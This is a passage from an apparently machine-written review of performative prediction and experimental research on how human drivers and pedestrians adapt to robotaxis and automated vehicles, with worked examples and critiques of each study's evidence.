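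When the software forecasts a gap of 10 m, drivers leave 8 m. The company updates the forecast to 8 m, and drivers leave 7 m. Further updates lead to gaps of 6.5 m and then 6.25 m. The gaps approach 6 m, where the forecast is correct because 3 + 6/2 = 6. Setting each forecast to the last round's average gap minimizes squared error on that round's data. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the threshold for ε is 1. Here the sensitivity ε is ½, the slope of the drivers' response, and the distance from 6 m halves each round.

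Now suppose that drivers react more strongly and leave 1.2 times the expected gap, minus 2 m. A gap of 10 m is stable, since 12 − 2 = 10. But if the company starts at 9 m, drivers leave 8.8 m, then 8.56 m, then 8.27 m, and the distance from 10 m grows by a fifth each round. By the 13th round the formula gives a gap below zero, so in reality the gap would shrink to zero. The company would then forecast no gap and drivers would leave none, so that forecast is stable too. From a start of 11 m, the gap would instead grow without limit. A company that started at exactly 10 m would see no problem until a small disturbance moved the gap away from 10 m.

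A forecast can also move the outcome in the opposite direction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a navigation service that predicts the duration of a trip. If the forecast is short, more people take the route and the trip gets longer. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes, and each minute the forecast is below 30 adds half a minute to the trip, while each minute above 30 removes half a minute. If each trip's duration becomes the next forecast, a forecast of 20 minutes leads to a trip of 35, a forecast of 35 to a trip of 27.5, and a forecast of 27.5 to a trip of 31.25. The forecasts alternate between too low and too high, and the error halves each time.

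### An accurate forecast of a worse outcome

A stable forecast is accurate, but the behavior it predicts can still be dangerous. At 6 m the company's forecast is perfect, but drivers are cutting in 4 m closer than they did in front of human drivers. If the car cutting in is 3 meters per second slower than the robotaxi, the time to collision drops from 3.3 seconds to 2. Over the same rounds the forecast error fell from 2 m to 1 m to 0.5 m, so an engineer who tracked only accuracy would have reported steady progress.

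The performatively optimal model is no safer in this example, because squared error is also lowest at 6 m. "Optimal" refers only to what the loss measures. A company that cares about gaps needs a loss that penalizes short ones, which would give it a reason to influence drivers' behavior as well as predict it. By the same invented formula, drivers would leave 10 m for a car that predicted 14 m and reacted firmly to anything shorter. Its forecast would be 4 m off, but drivers would leave as much room as they do for a human driver. This resembles Camara and Fox's proposal to replace a rare collision with frequent mild discomfort, and would also make the ride less smooth for passengers.

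Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always make accurate forecasts, even if people react abruptly, as long as the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the information the forecaster uses. He also proves that such forecasts can have the highest performative risk possible. For example, if an event happens with exactly the probability that the forecaster announces, announcing 50% is accurate but leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin flip, while announcing 100% is just as accurate and leaves no uncertainty. Retraining gives the forecaster no reason to switch from 50% to 100%.

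### Partial reactions and memory

The original framework assumes that everyone reacts to the current model, immediately, as if it were the first they had met. Many people on a street don't react to the software at all. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, split the data into a share that responds to the model and a share α that doesn't:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

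*P* is the behavior of the unresponsive share, which can drift over time for reasons unrelated to the robotaxis, such as the weather or a change in the law. If α stays constant, retraining now works as long as ε is less than γ/((1 − α)β), so unresponsive people make the loop easier to stabilize. In the runaway example, suppose a quarter of drivers can't tell a robotaxi from other cars and always leave 10 m. The slope falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and a company that starts at 9 m returns to 10 m instead of moving away from it. However, the stable point moves whenever *P* does. Retraining can keep up with slow drift, but when drift is fast, the model always fits the previous situation.

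Reactions also take time. A loan applicant may need months to build up a credit history that suits a bank's new model, an example given in Li and Wai's *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021). In Brown, Hod and Kalemaj's *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), the next distribution of data depends on the current one as well as on the model. In one version, people move only part of the way toward their full response each round. If drivers in the first robotaxi example moved a quarter of the way, the gaps would be 9.5, 9.06 and 8.68 m instead of 8, 7 and 6.5 m. They would still end up near 6 m, but only an eighth of the eventual change would happen in the first round. A company that measured gaps shortly after launch could conclude that drivers had hardly reacted.

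Memory can also destabilize the loop. In an example from Brown and colleagues, each outcome equals 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the forecast. Since the forecast is the previous outcome, the two effects add up, and retraining converges only if ε is below ½ rather than 1. Something similar could happen on a road if drivers copied each other's cut-ins as well as responding to the car. Brown and colleagues also study a company that waits for people to settle before it retrains. When groups of people learn at different speeds, waiting takes about as many rounds to reach equilibrium as retraining every round, but needs less retraining.

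### The 2026 results

Most of these guarantees require the surroundings to react only weakly to the model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem that probably has no fast method.

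Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by letting the company pick at random from several models. An online algorithm updates a model as each observation arrives. It is "no-regret" if, over time, its average loss gets as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Gradient descent has this property when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom). If a company keeps every model that a no-regret algorithm produces and picks among them at random, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture brings about.

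The proof needs no assumption about how people react. By definition, a no-regret algorithm does almost as well on the collected observations as any single model would have. Each observation is a random draw from people's response to the model in use at the time, so chance differences between the observations and that response average out. For example, in the earlier case with no stable forecast, a forecaster who retrains on only the last outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Using the average of all past outcomes instead gives forecasts of 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, which approach the optimal value of ½.

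The same argument covers people with memory and cities with several companies. An earlier theorem required the square root of the sum of the squares of the companies' εβ/γ values to be below 1. Two robotaxi fleets with a value of 0.8 each would fail that test, since their combined figure is 1.13, though either would pass alone. Farina and Perdomo's result doesn't need this condition.

Each new model takes time to deploy, and people take time to respond to it. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo give a procedure whose number of deployments grows with *d* log(1/δ), where *d* is the number of parameters and δ is the allowed distance from stability, measured in loss. Tightening δ from 1/100 to 1/10,000 roughly doubles the number of deployments, but would multiply it by about 100 or more under the online method. They prove that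 no method can do much better in the worst case when the required accuracy is high. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

These results have limited use for a robotaxi company. A number of deployments proportional to *d* is small only if the company is tuning a few settings, such as how the car treats cut-ins, because a neural network can have millions of parameters. The results also require a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. The theorems guarantee only stability, so the 6 m gap would satisfy them. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions can have the worst performative risk, and they leave open what would rule this out.

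### Strategic classification

Some people change how they appear to a model in order to get a better decision from it. Researchers call this strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues show that it is a special case of their framework in which the distribution map has a definite form. Begin with each person's original features *x*, such as a loan applicant's finances, and the true outcome *y*, such as whether they will default. Each person then changes *x* to the *x′* that maximizes

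$$u(x',\theta) - c(x',x)$$

which is the benefit of looking better to the model minus the cost of the change. The bank sees the new features together with the old outcomes. In the simplest version, everyone shifts their features by ε times the model's weights, so ε measures how cheap it is to manipulate the model. The bank moves first and applicants respond, and the bank's best choice in that game is the performatively optimal model. Retraining converges under the same condition as before, ε < γ/β.

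Pedestrians can manipulate a robotaxi in the same way. If the software treats a foot in the road as a sign that someone is about to cross, people can put a foot out to make the car stop. When many do so without meaning to cross, the sign becomes less reliable, and a retrained car might stop less readily for someone who is about to walk out. Applicants' manipulation in this model doesn't change whether they default, but a pedestrian who gets a car to stop will probably cross, so the car's prediction often turns out to be correct.

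Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that people can also change the data without trying to manipulate anything. Drivers who follow a navigation service onto a quiet road will congest it, for example. Similarly, a pedestrian who stops looking up at robotaxis after a few weeks has changed D(θ).

### Limits of the model in traffic

A robotaxi company doesn't know its distribution map and can learn about it only by putting cars on the road. Perdomo and colleagues' own test used real credit records but assumed how applicants would react. Recorded traffic mixes the effect of the software with everything else that changed in the meantime. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a way to separate the two. They split incoming cases into groups, assign each group a fixed prediction regardless of the truth, and swap the predictions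 at regular intervals. If cases of one kind become more or less common depending on the prediction they receive, the predictions are influencing the data. In simulations without any such influence, the method falsely detected it in up to 20% of runs. A robotaxi company could do something similar by making its cars more assertive in some districts than in others and swapping the districts every few weeks, but it would be experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

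The theory also treats the model as something that predicts, whereas a robotaxi acts, and pedestrians see only how it moves, not its forecasts. Two groups have adapted the theory to this. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that keeps a safety margin around a pedestrian's predicted path. Engineers set the margin from recorded behavior so that it covers, say, 95% of cases. But a car with a smaller margin drives differently, pedestrians respond differently, and the 95% no longer holds. The paper's method starts with a very cautious margin and updates the car's driving in steps. Before each step, it widens the measured margin by the most that pedestrians could change in response, which preserves the 95% coverage. To calculate that amount, engineers need an upper limit on how strongly pedestrians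 react to the car, which they don't know.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, let the margin and the behavior of other road users adjust to each other until both settle. They are certain to settle if the margin's sensitivity to behavior, multiplied by behavior's sensitivity to the margin, is below 1. In simulations with two and three agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over comparable methods. The other agents ran the same kind of planning software as the car, so they reacted to the car but did not learn to take advantage of it.

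The theory fits hostile people badly. A limit on sensitivity means that a small change in the software causes only a small change in behavior, but someone looking for ways to trap robotaxis might find a new one after a minor update and post it online. Farina and Perdomo's online result covers this case because it allows any reaction, but it guarantees only that no single model would have had a lower loss on the same data. If the loss measures forecast error, a car that people trap every day meets this standard as long as it correctly predicts being trapped. Other hostile behavior may not depend on the software. The man who egged Waymo's cars in Denver would presumably have done so whichever version they were running. That puts him in the unresponsive share of Lee and Zrnic's model, where a retrained model can predict his behavior but not change it.

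## Simulator and test-track experiments

If the game theory is right, people will take shorter gaps in front of a car they expect to yield, and their behavior will change as they learn how it drives. Both predictions are easier to test in a simulator or on a quiet test road than on a city street, where a robotaxi differs from other cars in how it looks, how it drives and where it operates, all at once.

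### One car, two labels

The simplest test changes what people believe about a car while keeping its driving the same. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test on a straight three-kilometer road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. Eighteen men drove their own cars and encountered a Toyota Prius driven by the same professional on every run. On some runs, the Prius had a fake laser scanner on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and its driver kept his hands low on the wheel, where they were hard to see. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz design because a person secretly does the machine's work.

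In each run, the participant first sat parked beside the road while the Prius approached at 40 km/h (25 mph). He lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. Then he followed the Prius for about a minute. Finally the Prius slowed down, which gave him a reason to overtake.

Participants signaled that they would pull out into significantly shorter gaps in front of the car they believed was driving itself. They also pulled back in closer to it after overtaking, at least once they had read something good about it. When they followed the car, half left more room than behind the human-driven version and half left less, with no overall difference. Soni and colleagues think the pattern depends on who has to keep the distance. When a driver pulls out or cuts back in ahead of the test car, that car has to avoid a collision, but when he follows it, he has to.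 On average, participants left less room only where the other car had to keep the distance, which is consistent with exploiting it.

Before the last three "self-driving" runs, each participant read a short note saying either that the car avoided risks and could fully detect its surroundings, or that it sometimes failed to detect things. After the positive note, the average signaled gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, or by about 14 meters at that speed. Participants who had read it also pulled back in only 1.3 seconds ahead of the Prius, compared with 1.7 seconds with no information. The negative note had no detectable effect. Some participants said they felt safe because someone in the car could take over. A robotaxi has nobody on board to do that, so negative information about one might have more effect. In a video-animation experiment cited by Soni and colleagues, cyclists who had read negative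 information yielded to automated cars more often.

The result is suggestive but fragile. The practice run always used the human-driven version, and the analysis seems to include it, since that version has 69 gap signals and 18 drivers could have given only 54 in the other three runs. If participants became bolder with practice, the order of the runs would explain some of the difference between the two labels. The two information groups also differed by 2.1 seconds before they had read anything, which is more than the effect of the good news. Participants signaled by lowering a hand and never pulled out, so a wrong judgment had no consequences.

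Other experiments with labels have had mixed results. Soni and colleagues report that in a German simulator, 17 drivers under time pressure were more likely to accept a gap at an intersection when the approaching car was automated. They also report a highway simulation by Fuest and colleagues (2020) in which marking automated cars did not change how people drove. In *Autonomy bias*, a much larger study, 1,133 people in British Columbia rated eight video clips of pedestrians and cars at a crosswalk. All the cars had human drivers, but the researchers described a random half of each person's clips as showing self-driving cars. On average, people rated the crossings as slightly less comfortable and safe when they believed the car was driving itself, but opinions varied widely.

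Differences in trust could explain much of this disagreement. In the Dutch test, drivers with more trust in the "self-driving" car signaled shorter gaps. Zhao and colleagues (2020) had 10 drivers in China follow an automated car. Those who believed in the technology followed more closely, skeptics stayed farther back, and neutral drivers showed no difference. Twelve of the 18 men in the Dutch test worked in science, technology or engineering, so they may have been more willing than the general public to rely on the car. If trust has this effect, the average reaction in a city would change with the number of people who trust robotaxis.

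### Traffic full of automated cars

Real automated cars also drive differently from human drivers, usually with more caution. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022), in *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, tested how drivers respond to such cars in a moving simulator in Gothenburg, Sweden. Ten men and eight women drove a three-lane highway four times, twice starting on the main road and twice merging from an on-ramp. Each time, the surrounding cars were either all human-driven and black or all automated and red. The automated cars kept longer gaps, drove at steadier speeds and changed lanes less.

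When the other cars were automated, drivers' average time gap to the car ahead fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds on the on-ramp run but rose from 3.0 to 3.5 seconds on the main road. On the same run, some drivers lengthened their gaps while others shortened them. Aramrattana and colleagues compared each driver's gaps and speeds in the two kinds of traffic, separately for each starting point, and found a significant difference in more than 90% of the comparisons.

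That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person drove in each situation only once, for about three minutes on the main road and often one minute on the ramp. Two short drives by the same person will usually differ even in the same traffic, and the experiment had no repeat drives to measure how much. The shorter gaps on the ramp may also have had little to do with people's beliefs about automation. The automated cars bunched up in the lane next to the ramp and drove more slowly there, which could have forced people to merge into whatever space they found.

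Drivers may also respond to how common automated cars are. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) put 36 drivers in a simulator where 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the other cars were automated and drove defensively. The researchers grouped the drivers by driving style, counted how often they turned left without yielding, and measured the distance they kept when changing lanes. As the automated share rose, aggressive and moderate drivers changed lanes more boldly, but only aggressive drivers turned left more boldly. Defensive drivers showed no significant change in either maneuver.

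Of the driving experiments, this one most closely resembles a growing robotaxi fleet, and it suggests that a minority of drivers could account for most of the exploitation. But the 36 participants were divided among three driving styles, so the groups were small and an effect on defensive drivers would have to be large to show up. The increase with the share of automated cars could have two causes. Drivers who don't check which kind of car is coming are more likely to meet one that yields, as in the worked example where a pedestrian can't tell the cars apart. Drivers who do check get more practice with cars that yield.

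Road layout also affects how people drive around automated cars. In a Dutch simulator experiment by Rad and colleagues (2021), summarized by Soni and colleagues, 51 people drove on a motorway with groups of two or three automated cars traveling close together. Drivers accepted shorter gaps when the automated cars had their own lane than when those cars were mixed with other traffic or absent. The gaps were up to 12.7% shorter at on-ramps.

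### Drivers who learn to resist

Most of these experiments are too short to show how people learn. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people meet the same simulated car dozens of times. People earned points for making progress and lost them for leaving the road or crashing. The car's software tried to slow the person down without crashing, for example by merging in front, and predicted that the person would respond to each move in the way that earned them the most points.

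Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter with an automated car and choosing whether to yield or pass. Another 10 drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practiced without automated cars until they scored like experts, so that later improvement would not just reflect better driving. Everyone went through 36 encounters, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. By the end, the online participants passed the car significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at first. The drivers also got further along the road in their last encounters than in their first. The car's moves had stopped working because its software was designed for people who kept responding as they had at the start.

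Sagheb and colleagues propose a model of the driver that can change in two ways:

$$a = \pi(s, z) \qquad\quad z' = g_s(s, a_R, a, z, \varphi) \qquad\quad \varphi' = g_l(s, a_R, a, \varphi)$$

Here *s* stands for the positions and speeds of both cars, *a* for the driver's action and *a_R* for the automated car's action. The driver's current strategy is *z*, which might be "defensive" or "aggressive", and φ is the set of rules by which the driver picks a strategy. A prime marks the value at the next step. The function *g_s* describes short-term reactions, and *g_l* describes how the rules change.

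Suppose a driver starts with the rule φ "if it merges in front of me, hang back". After a merge, *z* becomes defensive and the driver slows down. After several merges, φ may change to "if it tries to merge, speed up and block it", so the same move by the car now makes the driver aggressive. In the terms of performative prediction, φ is a kind of memory. Earlier methods either had no φ or held it constant, so the car would keep merging based on the prediction that the driver would slow down.

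The car can't observe *z* or φ, so it assigns probabilities to their possible values, updates those probabilities after each of the driver's actions, and chooses moves that should give good results over the whole series of encounters. The calculation gets harder with every additional person, and Sagheb and colleagues tested it only with one person at a time.

The first test used simulated drivers who became aggressive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, and defensive again after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the car with the fuller model crashed less and held the drivers back more than one that assumed fixed responses. The fuller model had an advantage because it already allowed for this kind of switch.

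The test with people is more convincing. Twenty drivers each had 60 encounters with the car with fixed assumptions, 60 with the same car with random noise added to its movements, and 60 with the car that expected people to adapt. All three slowed people down at first. By the end, drivers had learned to get past the first two, but the third still held them back on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection. The third car also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, though on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car. Participants found it the hardest to predict.

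Sagheb and colleagues saw a similar effect when 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a small drone. The drone spent significantly less time backing away when it varied how close people could come before it backed off than when it kept that distance fixed. This fits Fox, Camara and Markkula's argument that people hold back when they can't be sure a machine will yield. But varying the distance also makes the machine harder to anticipate, which could itself cause crashes on a road.

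The simulated car in these driving tests was trying to slow people down, and its software penalized a collision a tenth as heavily as the participants' scoring did, so it had much less to lose in the game of chicken. A robotaxi is in nearly the opposite position, because its company has far more to lose from a crash than most drivers do. The experiments didn't test whether people learn to exploit a car that always gives way. They do suggest that assertive driving, which Waymo has moved toward, may work better in its first weeks than later, once other drivers have worked out how to respond.

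### Pedestrians who learn to trust a signal

Designers have proposed displays that show pedestrians whether a driverless car will stop, as a substitute for eye contact with a driver. Experiments with these displays are also relevant to cars without them, because they show how quickly people come to rely on a machine that has always been accurate.

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, had 18 people walk along a virtual sidewalk until a waste container forced them into the road. An automated car then appeared 39 meters away, moving at 30 km/h. Its display showed either a green figure, meaning it would stop, or a yellow hand, meaning it would not. Each person did this 12 times, and for nine of the people the display was wrong once, in the ninth trial.

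Trust was high from the beginning. In all 207 trials with a correct display, people did what it indicated. In the nine trials with a wrong display, everyone waited, including those whose car had stopped despite showing the yellow hand. Ratings of trust and safety fell sharply in the trial with the wrong display and recovered in the next. Afterwards, only two of the 18 participants said the car had not behaved as expected, although nine had seen the fault.

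An experiment in a pedestrian simulator, reported in *External Human Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah et al., 2020), had a more worrying result. According to *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (Lee et al., 2024), participants had a series of encounters with a car that had a display, and when the display then wrongly indicated that the car was yielding, about 30% of them walked into its path and were hit. The two experiments may not conflict, because only four or five people in the other experiment saw the dangerous version of the fault, a green figure on a car that kept going. Even if 30% of people would step out in that situation, there would be about a one in five chance that none of those four or five did.

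The danger in both experiments was imaginary, which could have made people more or less cautious. Holländer and colleagues note that people may take more risks when a virtual car can't hurt them. But their headset worked only within a few meters, and some participants walked cautiously because they were afraid of hitting the real wall.

Practice with an experiment can be mistaken for learning about the car. In Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop*, people judged whether to cross in front of a driverless car in static scenes with various displays. Their decisions improved over time by the same proportion in every condition, whatever the display or the type of crossing. If people had been learning what particular signals meant, they should have improved more with some displays than with others, so much of the improvement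 may have come from getting used to the task.

A change in behavior that lasts across separate sessions is less likely to be a warm-up effect. *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (2022) tested 21 people in three sessions at a controlled outdoor site, where they held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. With experience, they felt safe when a yielding car was closer, provided that it had a display showing its status, what it had detected and that it meant to yield. The car really was stopping, so they may just have become better at judging when it was safe, although pedestrians learning to exploit the car would show the same change.

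### How close pedestrians let the car come

Millard-Ball's argument implies that pedestrians will accept shorter gaps in front of automated cars. Experiments give this little support when automated and conventional cars move in the same way. *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro et al., 2018) reports no significant difference between the shortest gaps people accepted in front of automated cars and in front of a conventional one. In a Dutch virtual-reality experiment by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2019), most people refused a two-second gap in front of either kind of car. Gap size, car speed and the type of crossing affected their decisions, but the type of car did not. For the same four-second gap, more people crossed when the car was moving at 20 km/h than at 10 km/h. The faster car was twice as far away, so people were probably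 judging distance more than time.

Holländer, Colley and colleagues (2019) found that pedestrians decided to cross sooner in front of cars with external displays (*Investigating the Influence of External Car Displays on Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior*).

*The Prevalence of Automated Vehicles (with eHMIs) May Influence Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (2024) offers another reason why the results vary. One group of participants met many automated cars with external displays, and another met few. People decided to cross earlier in front of whichever type of car they met more often. Familiarity would explain this even if participants didn't think automated cars were safer or easier to take advantage of. It also implies that pedestrians could hesitate more in front of a city's first robotaxis than in front of human-driven cars, and that this would reverse only if robotaxis became more common than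 human-driven cars.

Many of these studies ask participants to judge whether they would cross instead of having them cross. They press a button, lower a hand, or report how willing they would be to cross, as in Eisele and Petzoldt (2023), *Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians' willingness to cross*. This works well for comparing two cars under the same conditions, but the gap in seconds that they accept may not carry over to a street, where people may be late for work or looking at their phones.

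Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, compared how risky people consider driverless vehicles with how they behave around real ones. In a survey, 267 people who lived or worked in Greenwich, London, rated the risk to pedestrians about the same whether traffic was automated or human-driven. Hulse then observed people in a Greenwich space shared by pedestrians, cyclists and a small fleet of driverless shuttle pods. Of 66 people who reached a crossing point as a pod approached, 89% did not wait for it to pass, and most crossed in front. In earlier studies of ordinary traffic at unmarked crossing points, 60 to 65% did not wait.

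The comparison is loose because the pods carried a steward and moved at about 9 mph, slow enough that almost anyone would step out in front of them, and because Hulse did not observe human-driven vehicles at the same spot. Most of the people who crossed were within 10 meters of the pod, which Hulse classes as unsafe, but their early boldness faded, which Hulse reads as a sign of uncertainty. The survey respondents also answered before the trials began, so they had to imagine vehicles that the people on the path could see.

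## Experiments on public roads, and whether first reactions last

People in a simulator know that they are in an experiment and that the car can't hurt them. On a public road, researchers can watch people who don't know they are being studied and who could be hurt by the car, but have much less control over who takes part and over the traffic. Most of these experiments have used a human-driven car disguised as an automated one. They therefore mostly record a first encounter with the car, which lasts a few seconds.

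### A Cadillac marked "self-driving"

Jenness, Benedick and colleagues ran an experiment for NHTSA in 2019, which they describe in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (2026). They made 48 trips around a loop of Maryland highways in a Cadillac CT6. On some trips the car was unmarked. On the others it had a pod on the roof, the words "self-driving" on its sides and rear, and a lit sign at the back that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF".

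The same researcher drove every time, using one of two styles. In the manual style, the driver's hands were high on the wheel, and the car kept up with traffic, up to 5 mph over the speed limit, with small changes of speed. In the automated style, the driver's hands were out of sight, and the car kept to the speed limit using Super Cruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. An observer in the back seat recorded how passing drivers reacted, and radar and a forward-facing sensor measured gaps.

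| | Unmarked | "Automation ON" | "Automation OFF" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing drivers who stared for over 2 seconds | 2.9% | 30.8% | 28.4% |
| Passing drivers who looked surprised | 0.1% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Passing drivers who moved a lane farther away | 2.5% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Following drivers who tailgated | 11.1% | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| Drivers entering the lane ahead who cut in closely | 11.8% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

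Tailgating here means staying less than a second behind the car for at least 20 seconds, and a close cut-in leaves a gap of less than 0.6 seconds. Drivers also took longer to pass the marked car, between 5.5 and 6 seconds on average instead of about 4.5. In 28 passing cars, someone appeared to photograph it. Staring at the car could be dangerous, since earlier research linked glances away from the road of more than two seconds to a higher crash risk.

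Neither tailgating nor cut-ins differed significantly between the marked and the unmarked car, but for cut-ins this is weak evidence of no effect. The rate of close cut-ins was 13.5% for the two signs combined and 11.8% for the unmarked car. With 1,300 lane changes in the sample, the true effect of the signs could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% fewer close cut-ins to nearly 50% more.

Drivers tailgated the car significantly less when its sign read "ON" than when it read "OFF". They also looked surprised more often when it read "ON". Since the car was otherwise identical, Jenness and colleagues take this as evidence that drivers responded to the sign's meaning as well as to the car's odd appearance. The evidence is weaker for tailgating than for surprise. The tailgating rate with "ON" was close to the rate for the unmarked car, so the result that needs explaining is the higher rate with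 "OFF". The researchers also made many comparisons, and their test across all six combinations of appearance and driving style found no significant difference in tailgating.

The observer knew which sign was showing, which could have influenced judgments about surprise. Jenness and colleagues had planned to have the reactions coded from video by people who didn't know which sign was showing, but their cameras couldn't show other drivers clearly enough. No company was testing driverless cars in the area in 2019, so nearly everyone on the road probably thought they were seeing one for the first time. The experiment therefore measures first reactions well, but it gives little idea of how the same drivers would behave around their hundredth robotaxi, or around one with an empty driver's seat.

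### Ghost drivers

For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) at Stanford hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat, so that the driver's seat appeared empty. They filmed 67 people who met the car on campus, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle. Of the 30 they interviewed, 26 thought the car was driving itself. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of it, both on a day when the driver was approaching faster, stopping later and sometimes starting again just as a pedestrian was about to cross.

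People also forgave the car's mistakes. One person was upset when it crept toward them, but said they would have reacted much more negatively to a human driver. This patience may fade as the novelty wears off. Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that, novelty aside, people mostly kept to their usual habits, but their study had no ordinary car for comparison, and its subjects were on a university campus in Silicon Valley.

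In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) repeated the method at the University of Nottingham with 520 pedestrians. Their car gave way to everyone, and on most runs it had an external display. Of 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 37 trusted it to stop and 37 crossed in front of it. More than half of the 43 hadn't noticed the display before crossing. Respondents mainly said the car's speed and distance had mattered most to their decision, which fits the laboratory finding that the size of a gap matters more than the type of car.

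One of the six who didn't trust the car had seen it earlier and was curious whether it would stop. Large and colleagues cite other hidden-driver studies in which pedestrians played with the car to test its sensors, or were aggressive toward it. These early forms of exploitation and obstruction appeared before people had much experience with driverless cars.

A Dutch experiment did include an ordinary car. Li, Currano and colleagues, in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, observed 130 pedestrians and found that groups looked at the "driverless" car longer than people who were alone. With a normal car, groups looked for less time. The extra looking may be a novelty effect, since companions can point out an odd car to each other.

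Hiding a driver is hard to keep up for long. When Ford and Virginia Tech drove a van with a hidden driver around Arlington, Virginia, it became well known locally on social media and a television journalist found the driver, IBTimes UK reported. A researcher who wants to follow the same pedestrians for months needs a car that really has no driver.

### The Rochester shuttle

Drivers in Rochester, Minnesota, could meet the same automated vehicle day after day. The Med City Mover, a small shuttle with an operator on board, circled the downtown well below the speed of other traffic. For *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle*, Morris, Craig and colleagues (2024) collected data on 27 days between late May and the end of August. They watched crossings, rode the shuttle, and drove their own cars around the same route for comparison.

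Drivers cut in front of the shuttle 182 times over 191 straight stretches of road, and in front of the researchers' cars 14 times over 200. More dangerously, some drivers overtook vehicles that had stopped for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, where the overtaking driver may not see the person until it is too late. At crosswalks without signals, this happened 10 times in 55 crossings that involved the shuttle, and five times in 924 that did not. The shuttle itself yielded to pedestrians in about 95% of cases when it turned at traffic lights, compared with 84% for ordinary vehicles.

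Morris and colleagues also report a nearly 30-fold increase in the risk of drivers overtaking the shuttle as it turned at traffic lights. That figure is doubtful. With no pedestrian present, drivers overtook the shuttle in three of 73 signal cycles and ordinary vehicles in 11 of 831, so the rate was only about three times as high for the shuttle.

The main cause seems to have been the shuttle's low speed. At the Minnesota State Fair, 85 people watched videos in which they followed either the shuttle or a white van until it stopped at a crosswalk. When the vehicle had been moving at 10 mph, 62% said they would pass the shuttle and 56% the van, compared with 49% and 44% at 25 mph. The effect of speed was statistically significant, but the effect of the vehicle's appearance was not. The shuttle's flashing hazard lights probably also encouraged people to go around it. In an online survey, more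 than half of those shown the lights thought the shuttle was loading or unloading passengers, and 38% said they would pause and then go around it, compared with 15% when it showed an ordinary turn signal.

The experiment also tested whether the shuttle had changed how people drove when it wasn't there. At traffic lights, ordinary drivers yielded to pedestrians about equally often on its route (83.5%) and off it (83.2%). At crosswalks without signals they yielded more on the route, but the comparison site had heavier traffic and was closer to an interstate. If people adapted to the shuttle, the change does not seem to have spread to other encounters, at least within one summer.

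These numbers don't carry over to robotaxis, which usually travel closer to the speed of traffic. They may apply when a robotaxi hesitates or stops in a lane, because the driver behind it then has the same reason to go around. The researchers pooled the whole summer's data, so their results don't show whether people cut off the shuttle more in August than in May.

### Twenty minutes at a crossing in Guangzhou

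The road experiment closest to a working robotaxi service took place in Guangzhou, China. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, had 33 people cross a road at a crosswalk without traffic lights, as many times as they safely could in 20 minutes. The crosswalk was in an area where commercial robotaxis operate. Pony.ai also provided a car that drove back and forth over the crosswalk, with a safety driver who never had to step in. Participants rated their trust in automated vehicles before and after.

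Chang and colleagues conclude that trust rose significantly, but their table does not establish this. The effect of timing (before or after the crossings) has a *p*-value of 0.2, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. Timing is significant only in its interaction with a questionnaire score for how comfortable people feel, as pedestrians, dealing with automated cars. Each extra point on that score was associated with 0.69 more points of trust before the crossings and 0.82 more after.

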